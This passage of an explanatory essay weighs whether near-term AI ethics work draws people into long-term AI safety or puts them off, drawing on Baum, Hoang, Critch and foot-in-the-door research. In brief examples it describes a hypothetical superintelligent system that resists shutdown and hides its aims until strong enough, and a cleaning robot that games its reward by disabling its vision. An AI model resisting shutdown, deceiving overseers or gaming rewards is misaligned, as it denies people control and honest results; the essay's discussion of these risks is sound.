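# Does near-term AI ethics work recruit people into long-term AI safety, or put them off?

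## Two kinds of concern about AI and the question of recruitment

Near-term AI ethics is work on harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that exist now or are expected very soon, such as bias, loss of privacy and manipulative recommendation. Long-term AI safety is work to prevent catastrophe from AI far more capable than existing systems. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who worry about such a catastrophe have argued that near-term work helps their cause, because people who are first concerned about biased or manipulative algorithms come to take the larger danger seriously. Critics answer that promoting near-term work for that reason is disingenuous. Others object that the arguments linking the two subjects are weak, and that careful listeners who notice this reject the whole topic.

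A biased hiring model is a simple example of the near-term concern. Suppose a company whose managers used to favour men trains a model on their past decisions to rank job applicants. The model learns which details in an application went with an offer, including some that merely correlate with being a man, and so ranks women below equally qualified men. This happens even though nobody designed the model to discriminate, because it was trained to predict whom the managers would have hired. The example is invented, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list hiring prospects, credit scores and criminal records among the things that biased automated decisions can affect.

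The standard, deliberately cartoonish example of the long-term concern is a system far better than any human at planning and persuasion whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the argument that this would end in disaster. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not have sensible goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals serve nearly every final goal. For example, a system will make more paperclips if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps its goal unchanged. Such a system would resist shutdown and compete with people for resources, although no one built it to do either, and it might hide this until it was strong enough to win. Häggström, a mathematician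 whose sympathies lie with AI safety, concedes that the framework lacks the certainty of a theorem, but he thinks it has stood up to more than a decade of scrutiny. The argument also assumes that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and can do so fairly soon, and hiring models are not evidence for that assumption.

The two cases do share a gap between what the designers specified and what somebody wanted. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, so both cases can be described as alignment failures, but people disagree about whether they should be. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers often diagnose a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems whose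 historical inequities the technology encodes and scales up. Safety researchers therefore treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as one of justice. On the ethics reading, the hiring model did what a discriminatory firm had been doing for years, and the question is whose interests the objective served. Bristow and colleagues find it euphemistic to call such a decision a mere "misalignment". A person could spend a career on hiring models without ever describing them in alignment terms, which make them look like small versions of the paperclip system.

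### How two communities formed

Worry about very capable machines is nearly as old as AI research. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of self-improving machines that would far surpass human intelligence. When the first predictions of human-level AI failed, the field entered a slump known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. Many came to think that grand forecasts hurt their respectability. In the 2010s, deep learning began to produce systems with obvious commercial uses, which drew attention to AI's present effects and made the old forecasts look less foolish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led more people to take the forecasts seriously, and a backlash followed. Kate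 Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that such fears distracted from discrimination that algorithms were already producing. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum distinguished "futurists", who say that attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term, from "presentists", who say that it should go to existing and near-term AI. Neither group is quite the same as a field of ethics or safety. Some futurists want to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do) because it is the grand ambition of their science. Others focus on AI because they believe future lives count as much as present ones and think AI could change the course of civilisation. The presentists include people like Crawford, but most are engineers who work on current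 systems because they can test them, and many of these engineers regard social consequences as someone else's job. A claim about how contact with near-term ethics affects "near-term" people could therefore be true of the engineers but false of the ethicists.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems. Long-term safety took its framing from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on existential risk from AI. Much of its early staff and money came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and critics have faulted the field for the uniform outlook that came with those ties. Near-term ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and expanded as deployed systems caused documented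 harms. Its own conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), began in 2018.

In 2019, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. One was concerned with immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the other with less certain ones such as broad superhuman capabilities. They thought the apparent disconnect was a mistake and, like Baum, wanted the two sides to cooperate.

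Published research on AI ethics and AI safety shows a clear separation between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT and 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. It classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged, a category that includes papers that mention the other field in passing. 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand. Their scores agreed only loosely with the model's at first, and substantially after they had read its reasons and adjusted some of their own scores, so the final agreement is less independent than it looks. Still, 95 per cent is high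 enough that the separation would remain clear even if many papers were misclassified.

The count is limited evidence about recruitment because it covers texts rather than people. Someone who published on fairness in 2019 and on alignment in 2024, without citing either field in the paper on the other, would appear in it only as two disengaged papers. Not everyone who enters AI safety has the division in mind. Häggström recalls that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, had believed only months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms.

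### What the near/long distinction runs together

The usual vocabulary makes it hard to say what would change if someone moved from near-term to long-term concerns. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed published definitions of the two terms and found that writers used them for several different contrasts at once, sometimes defining "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the power of the technology in the same passage. They separated four dimensions, which apply to the two examples above as follows.

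| Dimension | What varies | Biased hiring model | Paperclip system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI, or much more advanced AI | Current | Far more advanced |
| Impacts | Effects on society now, or much further into the future | Mostly immediate | Later and perhaps permanent |
| Certainty | Well-understood effects, or speculative ones | Fairly well understood | Speculative |
| Extremity | Effects of any size, or very large ones in particular | Serious for those affected | Possibly all of humanity |

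The examples make the distinction look cleaner than it is because they sit at opposite ends of every row. Each dimension is a spectrum, and an issue can be at one end of the first and the other end of the second. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. This question concerns current capabilities and very long-term impacts, and they say most of their own research is of this kind. Issues can also fall in the middle. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* proposes studying what present research trends could lead to over the next 5 to 15 years, a period close enough to current trends that people can prepare now and far enough off that the effects have not already become entrenched.

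This affects who counts as a recruit. Suppose a researcher who starts with biased hiring comes to worry that such systems will entrench today's inequalities for generations. She is now concerned with impacts much further in the future, but the AI capabilities that concern her have hardly changed. She has not joined long-term AI safety as defined at the start, but a survey that asked whether she now cared about the long-term effects of AI would count her as a convert.

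Some of the disagreements behind these dimensions are normative, such as whether people alive today, or the worst off, have a special claim on us. Others are empirical and concern how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can do useful work now on systems that do not yet exist. Prunkl and Whittlestone give a case in which the labels hid the real issue. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, argued against Bostrom by citing survey evidence that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today. Someone who took up long-term safety might have changed their mind about any of these questions, and near-term work on bias is more likely to affect some of them than others. It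 could easily show someone that designers fail to foresee what their systems do, but it is harder to see how it would change their estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

The label "long-term" has also become outdated. It came into use when estimates of the time until advanced AI still tended to run to decades. Baum (2016) described one group of experts as wanting action even though superintelligent machines might be "decades or centuries away". In June 2024, Häggström noted that estimates had run to decades as late as 2020 and 2021 but were now often under ten years, and he proposed dropping "long-term" altogether.

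Bristow and colleagues have a different complaint, that the terms favour one side. They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate, since bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle the people who work on these problems by implying they are short-sighted. "Long-term" can be self-congratulatory, since it implies that people who apply it to themselves see further. They find "ethics" and "safety" no better, because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and people who face discriminatory policing may reasonably see it as a matter of safety. They also warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes, which overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people. The terms are still used, for example in *Near-term AI ethics*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The slight also matters for recruitment,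 because telling people in near-term ethics that their field is a good first step towards a more important one ranks their field lower, and they have reason to hear it that way.

### Three questions that people argue as one

The gateway claim is that near-term AI ethics work leads people to take up long-term AI safety who would not otherwise have done so. Baum made an early version of this claim. He expected that if more AI researchers came to care about the social effects of near-term AI, some of them would also come to appreciate the ethical case for caring about long-term effects. He offered this as a plausible mechanism and had no data on how many would.

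The claim that near-term ethics work recruits people into long-term safety is causal, so it counts only those who would not have entered the field otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students take a course on algorithmic bias and six of them later go into long-term safety. If four of the six would have done so anyway, the course recruited two. Nobody can directly observe who would have done so anyway, so estimating the effect requires comparing the students with similar people who did not take the course. Similar people are hard to find, because those who sign up for a course on the harms of AI may already worry about AI.

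Counting recruits cannot settle whether it is honest to run the course for that purpose. That is a moral question, and it depends on what the organisers intend and what they tell the students. People who favour near-term work as field-building (deliberate effort to increase the number, skill or standing of people working on a problem) may say so openly or keep it to themselves. They may also value the work on bias for its own sake and regard any recruits as a bonus.

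The repulsion claim is that weak arguments linking present harms to long-term risk make some people less willing to consider long-term risk at all. A weak argument is one whose premises, even if granted, give little support to its conclusion. If a lecturer says that biased hiring models show AI will one day escape human control, a student can accept everything about the hiring models and still have been given almost no reason to believe the conclusion. If the lecturer says only that the models show how designers can fail to specify what they want, the argument is much better, though it reaches a much smaller conclusion. Many real arguments fall between these two, and people may disagree about whether a given one is weak.

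It matters who the field loses as well as how many. A sceptic here is someone who has met a case for long-term AI safety and is not convinced by it. Suppose three students leave the course as firmer sceptics than they would otherwise have been. If they are the three who most reliably check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the field has lost people it needs, and those who remain are on average less critical than the class that enrolled. If the three were hostile from the outset and the lecture merely gave them something to quote, the field has lost much less. A weak argument can also change the make-up of the field without driving anyone away, if it wins over credulous students and leaves careful ones as doubtful as before.

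Any combination of answers is consistent. The course may recruit two students and repel three others, in which case the gateway and repulsion claims are both true of it. It may recruit two and repel none, perhaps because the lecturer never mentions long-term risk and the two find their own way to it. All six may have been coming anyway while the bad argument still puts off three, or the course may change no one's mind. In each of these four situations, the lecturer may have announced her hopes on the first day or concealed them throughout. The number of people near-term work recruits therefore does not show whether it is honest.

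Logical independence does not rule out influence in practice. Students who discover a concealed motive may distrust the subject for that reason alone. If a study found these students less willing to consider long-term risk, researchers would need to separate the effect of the concealment from the effect of the arguments the students heard.

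## The case that near-term work brings people to long-term safety

Near-term AI ethics work could lead someone to long-term AI safety by several routes. The technical problems in the two fields might turn out to be the same. Good work on present systems might make machine-learning researchers more willing to listen to people who worry about future ones. Skills and contacts might carry over between the fields, and a person who has done something small about the harms of AI might find it easier to agree to something larger. These mechanisms depend on different assumptions, so one could fail while the others hold.

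### Shared technical problems

Near-term work can introduce people to one of the central worries of long-term safety in a system they can inspect. Suppose a video site trains its recommender, the program that chooses what to show next, to maximise the minutes people spend watching. Watching time is a poor stand-in for what viewers want, so if alarming videos about vaccines hold people's attention, the recommender will show them widely, even though nobody at the company wants viewers to believe that vaccines are dangerous. An engineer who tries to fix this learns that it is hard to write down what people want, and that a stronger optimiser can make a bad objective more harmful.

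In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, posted on the EA Forum in February 2020, Lê Nguyên Hoang argued that aligning present-day algorithms should be the top priority of effective altruism, whether or not one worries about AGI. Hoang, a mathematician and science YouTuber working with a small group in Lausanne, based his case on recommender algorithms. By his figures, YouTube's two billion users watched a billion hours of video a day, 70 per cent of it on the site's recommendation. He concluded that YouTube's algorithm had more control over the flow of information than any other.

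In most of the post, Hoang argued that better recommendations could do good directly, and a reader could accept this without ever thinking about AGI. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists, and he asked readers to suppose that better information could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, or 14,000. He made similar arguments for recommending effective charities, help with mental health, meat substitutes and lessons in probabilistic thinking.

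Hoang says existential risk is why he cares so much about short-term alignment, which he sees as the most effective way to raise the chance of aligning AGI. One reason is that he thinks it is much easier to convince scientists, philosophers, engineers, managers and politicians to put time and money into alignment if the subject is present-day systems. He expects that aligning AGI will take thousands of such people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. "So let's start recruiting them, one after the other," he writes, with arguments that they will find more compelling. He also expects research on present systems to be good practice for harder ones, and aligned recommender systems to promote videos that make long-term concerns more respectable.

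Hoang wants to recruit people to work on alignment, but he does not say that they must come to worry about AGI. An engineer who spent her career on YouTube's recommender and never thought about AGI would serve his purpose if her methods later helped to align it. But she would not have taken up long-term safety, which the gateway claim requires.

Hoang's evidence that people are easy to convince is anecdotal. Commenting elsewhere on the forum as len.hoang.lnh, he described discussions of about 30 minutes with people from social science, healthcare, education, the media and other fields. He reported that essentially all of them acknowledged they had overlooked the importance of aligning recommenders. But they were talking face to face with an enthusiast, the claim they accepted was about present systems, and some of them were already AI safety researchers. The post also mentions a researcher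 in Morocco whom the group had persuaded to work on these questions and who was building a team, but he too was recruited to short-term alignment.

A commenter objected that Hoang had not compared this work with other ways of doing good. Hoang replied that the impact of recommenders is very hard to quantify, and cited a Facebook experiment in which users who saw fewer negative posts for a week then posted more positive ones. They were arguing about the work's direct value. The experiment is evidence that a feed can influence what people post, but it does not show what leads an engineer into long-term safety.

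Much of Hoang's argument goes the other way, from long-term concerns to near-term ones. He was writing for effective altruists, some of whom had shown him what he calls contempt for short-term agendas. In his comments he argued that anyone who fears AGI and accepts the orthogonality thesis should also fear recommenders, since they seem to be the most sophisticated maximisers in existence. To get from recommenders to long-term safety, an engineer must also accept that the failure persists or gets worse in far more capable systems, and that useful work on those systems is possible now.

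She may also draw a different lesson. The video site's recommender does not hide its aims or resist being switched off, and if watching time brings in advertising money, the company is getting much of what it wanted. She could reasonably decide that the business model is at fault and go to work for a regulator. Researchers could test the mechanism by comparing engineers who have spent years on recommenders with similar engineers who have spent them on something like image compression. If the first group were no more inclined to take up long-term safety, then experience with the shared problem would not be what brings people into the field.

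### Credibility among machine-learning researchers

A researcher may never consider the arguments for long-term risk if she thinks only cranks make them. The credibility mechanism depends on the assumptions that this is a common reason for dismissing the subject and that good technical work can remove it. She would read a sound paper about present systems, come to respect the people who wrote it, and listen when they raise concerns about long-term risk.

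The obvious example of such work is by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The team, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of machine-learning systems. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. In their opinion, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and doing so could lead to needless and imprecise speculation. They asked instead how an imaginary robot that cleans offices could go wrong, and described five problems:

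- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
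- **Distributional shift.** It takes habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

None of this requires a clever robot, but some of the proposed remedies go wrong in ways that would matter more in a powerful system. Designers cannot list every object that the robot should leave alone, so they might penalise it for changing anything, with a penalty that grows as the office departs from its initial state. The robot would then spare the vase, but it would also resist changes that people make, because these increase the penalty too. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. This needs a definition of passivity, and a robot that suddenly stops acting while it carries a heavy box may do a lot of damage. Someone interested only in robots can treat this as an engineering problem,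 but someone who worries about superintelligence will also notice that a penalty for causing harm has produced a machine that opposes human interference.

The paper doesn't depend on a belief in existential risk. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher concerned about human extinction from AI, remarked in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that it "reads perfectly" to someone who finds the idea ridiculous. But machine-learning researchers could take up the five problems and respect the people who posed them while remaining as dismissive of catastrophe as before. The work would then have gained credibility without bringing those researchers to long-term safety.

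*Concrete Problems* is also a poor example of near-term AI ethics. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but they set it aside as a different class of problem. Any credibility they won came from technical safety work on near-term systems, and an audit of a biased hiring model would not necessarily win the same credibility. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces AI safety with the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems*, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's definitions with real deployments to look for what they leave out. The paper's list of problems had evidently become common vocabulary, but neither later work measured whether people who learned it came to worry about advanced AI.

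In *Can we convince people to work on AI safety without convincing them ...*, Brian Tan (2020) asked the EA Forum whether people would take up safety work if they did not expect AGI before 2100. Someone working on existential risk had told him that this was possible and that more AI researchers were now paying attention to safety, but had not elaborated. Tan had also interviewed a leading AI professor in the Philippines who thought AGI would not come this century but wanted to do a project on making AI models more explainable, which Tan believed would help safety research. Tan asked whether the field could grow on arguments for explainable and safe AI alone.

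A user called Jia answered with Critch's remarks and concluded that, since many safety issues affect current systems, people who already care about existential risk could concentrate on the ones that are new to advanced systems. Another user, kokotajlod, offered a script that doesn't commit to a date. ItLists these claims: AGI might come this century and probably will come eventually, it is an existential risk, preparing for it will take a great deal of research and policy work, and very few people are doing any. In a second comment, kokotajlod added that there was a good chance of convincing people about this century anyway. Tan had asked about recruiting people through explainability and present-day safety, but neither answer supports that route, and kokotajlod's script does not mention present harms.

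Whether Tan's professor counts as a success depends on whether the goal is useful research or recruitment. He already wanted to study explainability when he and Tan spoke, so nobody had to persuade him. If he goes ahead, people who worry about AGI may get useful research from someone who thinks it is more than a lifetime away, and they might be content with that. But they would not have recruited him, and he might well stop contributing if the problems that matter for AGI turned out to differ from those that interest him.

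### Skills, contacts and the use of ethics research

Someone who has spent years working on fairness knows how to measure a model's effects on people and may have dealt with companies and regulators. If a long-term safety organisation then advertises a post, she may be better qualified than another machine-learning researcher, and she may know somebody who works there. This assumes that the two kinds of work need similar skills and that people in the two fields meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh documented that the two fields' published literatures are almost entirely separate, which gives some reason to doubt that their researchers meet, although people can know one another without citing one another. The argument would be wrong if people from near-term ethics needed as much retraining as other machine-learning researchers and got their posts through contacts they would have had anyway.

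Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave reasons to think that ethics research is useful for the long term. He gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it helps with "existential safety", which means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. He also scored each area's educational value and its neglect, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what he thought was needed.

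| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Fairness and accountability score higher than side effects and robustness, both on the *Concrete Problems* list. Critch gives the lowest scores to areas where companies already have strong commercial incentives to make products that are reliable and suit their customers, because extra research in those areas would mostly bring powerful systems into use sooner.

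Critch thinks fairness research makes people ask how to encode a value that serves a whole society, and gives them a stronger sense of civic responsibility. It may also alert them that it is unfair to expose all of humanity to a risk without giving it a say. Fairness research also helps with what he calls governance demands, the social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company can more easily dismiss a demand if nobody knows how to meet it. Researchers who publish workable methods for fairness remove that excuse, and he thinks this strengthens the case for governing AI in general.

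Critch comes closest to arguing that near-term work leads people to long-term safety when he discusses accountability. He observes that drug companies need authorisation and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses, while technology companies may develop almost any algorithm in private. Some researchers already dislike AI products whose workings outsiders can't examine. Critch hopes that work on accountability will make them equally uneasy about companies that are just as closed to outsiders, including those trying to build AGI. But he adds that the research would be useful even if it didn't change their minds.

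Critch's scores, which he calls "entirely subjective", do not measure recruitment. Fairness gets a 5 for educational value, which he defines as what a researcher already motivated by existential safety would gain from learning about an area. He notes that people with other aims have done most fairness research, and he hopes that more people who care about existential safety will study it. Like much of Hoang's post, this is advice to people concerned with long-term safety to take up near-term work.

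Other researchers disputed the ratings. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, defended alignment research, arguing that developers with better control over what their systems try to do are less likely to end up with systems that do what nobody wants. He suspected that most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of the size of various risks. Daniel Filan objected that accountability is not good in itself, because established firms can capture a regulator and turn its rules against newcomers, though he agreed that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help. If Filan is right, an 8 is too generous for many forms of accountability. Neither objection affects the gateway claim much, since a field can attract future safety researchers whether or not its results help with safety.

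### From a small commitment to a larger one

A student who joins a reading group on biased algorithms has made a small commitment. The organisers may later invite her to a weekend workshop, then to a course on advanced AI, and then to apply for a funded research place. Each step is small compared with what she has already done. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern called the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one.

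The name "foot-in-the-door" comes from Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*. In one experiment, householders who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were much more likely than others to accept a large billboard in front of their house later. A popular explanation, self-perception, is that people see themselves helping, conclude that they are helpful, and act accordingly the next time someone asks.

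Later reviews found a real but modest effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the existing experiments and found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. For example, if half of the people asked had first received a small request, and half of everyone agreed to the large one, a correlation of that size would mean that 58.5 per cent of those who received the small request agreed, compared with 41.5 per cent of those who did not. The effect appeared only when the topic was prosocial, as reducing the harms of AI presumably is. The time between the requests made no difference, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that the effect works over a career. However, self-perception theory predicts that the effect depends on how much effort the first request takes, and Dillard and colleagues did not find that link and judged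 the theory seriously flawed.

In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) pooled 217 results, with 31,242 participants, from experiments in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then faced another moral choice. The first good act reliably led to further good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies, where a small prosocial request is followed by a larger one. The difference there was 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). They found reliable moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to behave worse afterwards, only where the second choice was about bad behaviour, such as cheating. The experiments therefore give little support to the worry that an engineer who has audited a hiring model will feel she has done her share and need not bother with extinction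 risk.

How the requests are made matters too. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identified six processes that can influence the outcome, including commitment, conformity and reactance (the urge to resist pressure). *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied who made the second request and whether it came immediately or two days later, and found increased agreement in all but one condition. Payment may weaken the effect. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (Burger and Caldwell, 2003), some participants received a dollar for signing a petition about homelessness. They were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive. Many people who do near-term ethics work are paid for it, so they can also explain their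 work by the money, although a dollar for a signature is a very imperfect model of a job.

Choosing a career differs greatly from agreeing to the requests in these experiments. Agreeing to a petition or a billboard takes one decision, whereas changing fields can take months of thought and affects a person's income and training. It also usually requires a change of belief. Someone who doesn't accept that advanced AI could cause extinction can still attend another meeting out of consistency or politeness, but she probably won't spend ten years on the problem. The experiments are therefore better evidence that near-term work leads people to take early steps, such as joining a course, than that it leads them to change fields. A career in near-term ethics is also a much bigger commitment than the small first request in the experiments. After ten years, a researcher has a reputation and perhaps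 a permanent post, and both make it harder to leave.

Organisers could test the mechanism by inviting a random half of a group of students to a short project on algorithmic bias, then later offering the whole group places on a long-term safety course. If the invited half took up places no more often than the rest, the small commitment would not be helping. To learn anything about careers, organisers would have to follow both halves for years.

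### Joining two ways of seeing a problem

Hoang's plan to use the arguments that people find most compelling has a counterpart in research on social movements. In 1986, David Snow and three colleagues published *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (the term is unrelated to AI alignment). In the paper, a frame is a scheme that people use to interpret events. Frame bridging links two frames that are ideologically compatible but have no organisational connection. Typically, a group of people already share a movement's grievance but have never been in touch with it, so the movement mainly has to find them and tell them that it exists.

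Some engineers fit this description. An engineer who has watched an optimiser exploit a bad objective, and who already suspects that more capable systems will do worse, may need only a reading list and an introduction. But many people in near-term ethics have heard of long-term safety and think it misdescribes the problem, because they see a biased hiring model as an injustice, not a failure of control. To attract them, a movement would need one of the more demanding processes that Snow and his colleagues describe. It could widen its own aims to include what potential supporters care about (frame extension), or get them to replace their old understanding of the problem with a new one (frame transformation).

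The gateway claim is thus most plausible for people who already accept most of the premises of long-term safety but haven't yet come across the field. These people are also the most likely to find it on their own. Snow and his colleagues treat a match between frames as a necessary condition for taking part in a movement, so many people could agree with long-term safety and still stay in their present jobs.

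## The objection that the strategy is disingenuous

Hoang proposed recruiting scientists and engineers with the arguments they would find most compelling. One could object that this is bad faith, because the persuader offers a reason that is not her own and expects the listener to reach a conclusion that the reason does not support.

The charge of disingenuousness fits someone who gives a reason that isn't her own, knows it doesn't fully support her conclusion, and relies on the listener not to notice. A vegetarian who cares only about animals might tell a friend who is short of money that lentils are cheap. She isn't being disingenuous, because although that isn't why she eats lentils, it is true and a good reason for her friend to buy them. A lecturer who sincerely believes that biased hiring models prove AI will escape human control is giving his students a weak argument, but he is mistaken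 rather than disingenuous because the reason is his own.

People who do this may think their motive is respectable. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, a post on the EA Forum, describes people who keep quiet about what they believe because they think saying it now would be counterproductive. The Overton window is the range of opinions that the public will take seriously. When what they believe falls outside it, these people say something weaker or related, hoping to make the general idea seem normal. That description fits someone who expects AI to kill everyone and lectures on recommender algorithms only because audiences will put up with that topic.

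The objection doesn't obviously apply to Hoang, because his case for better recommendations supports the work he asked engineers to do. He also published his hopes about AGI, though on a forum for effective altruists, where YouTube's engineers were unlikely to see them.

### Convincing someone and tricking them

In a discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter used an imaginary conversation to show how a listener can be misled without hearing anything false. The commenter was replying to a post that distinguished specific arguments for working on AI, which describe how it would cause a catastrophe, from general ones. A general argument claims only that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive this century, and that influencing it is probably one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. The poster thought the general argument was stronger and wanted introductory courses to begin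 with it, leaving the question of what to do until people already cared.

Alice, an AI safety researcher, tells Bob that AGI is fairly likely within a century and would have a huge impact, so it is important to deal with it now. Bob agrees, but he is thinking of AGI that discriminates against people of colour, and of armies that adopt it because their rivals have. When he asks what he can do, Alice tells him that AGI must not pursue goals nobody intended, so he should work on learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Bob does. The commenter felt that Alice had "tricked" Bob into this work rather than convincing him to do it, and that, given his concerns, he should have been campaigning against military AI.

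Alice may believe everything she told Bob. The commenter thought she had explained why Bob should care about one thing and then told him what to do if he cared about another, without noticing that the two were different. She used Bob's worries to motivate him to work on hers. He may even have made one of his own worries worse, because he has spent his time making systems easier to direct, and a system that reliably does what its operators intend is more useful to an army.

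The post's author accepted much of this, and replied that people persuaded by a specific argument should fix the problem it describes, rather than one that others tell them to fix. But the author had meant an argument too general to point to any particular line of work. Someone who accepts it knows only that AI is important, and must still think carefully about what will go wrong. The commenter agreed that general arguments can be useful because they can prompt people to look for more specific ones.

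Because they agree, Alice has a fairly simple remedy. When Bob mentions discrimination and war, she can tell him that she is worried about something else, explain why, and let him decide whether he shares the worry. The drawback is that he may not. Bob's concerns were about future AGI, but discrimination and weapons are also familiar subjects in near-term AI ethics, and a student who goes from a fairness workshop to an alignment job could easily be in his position. Bob is imaginary, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens.

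### "AI safety" as a euphemism

A misleading label can have the same effect as what Alice did, even without a conversation. In his 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said that people who cared about human extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. The phrase had become respectable around 2015 and 2016, partly because of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Critch was "not sure that was a mistake", because before 2018 it was hard to get computer scientists to discuss bad outcomes of any kind. Researchers were used to writing grant applications that promised benefits to society and left out possible harms.

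Critch thought that by 2020 the euphemism "AI safety" had become a problem. He had often heard people remark that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which was baffling to anyone who took the words literally, since a car that crashes is unsafe. He wanted people to say "existential safety" when they meant preventing extinction.

A listener who posted notes on the interview wrote that the unqualified term "AI safety" creates a bait-and-switch for both groups. An engineer who joins an "AI safety" group to stop cars crashing may find that her colleagues want to prevent extinction and don't count her work as AI safety, while someone who joins to prevent extinction may find a group that works on cars. But "bait-and-switch" suggests an intention to deceive, and Critch's own complaint was that the term confused people. The term was a euphemism, and it misled people because only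 some of them understood it.

His excuse for it depends on how hard the subject was to raise, and he thought it had become easier. His "very rough impression" was that at least 30 per cent of the people you might meet at a leading machine-learning conference would now acknowledge that AI might destroy humanity, compared with about none six years earlier. He was counting only those polite enough to discuss it with him, and they included people who thought extinction was inevitable and not worth resisting. Still, if the figure is anywhere near right, a speaker in 2020 had less need for a euphemism than one in 2014.

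Critch's own paper on the subject, written with David Krueger, was more direct. They discussed extinction throughout and asked readers to suppose that the risk was real, without arguing about how likely it was. Critch hoped the paper would be useful both to readers who put the risk at 1 per cent and to those who put it at 30 per cent. He expected anyone unwilling to think about extinction at all to find it hard to read, but they would at least know what they were rejecting.

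### Three people who teach fairness

The objection applies very differently to a researcher who values fairness for its own sake, an organiser who hides his real purpose, and an organiser with the same purpose who is open about it, though all three hope that near-term work will lead people to alignment. For each, we can ask whether the audience would object if they learned that person's reasons, and whether the argument they heard supports what that person wants them to do.

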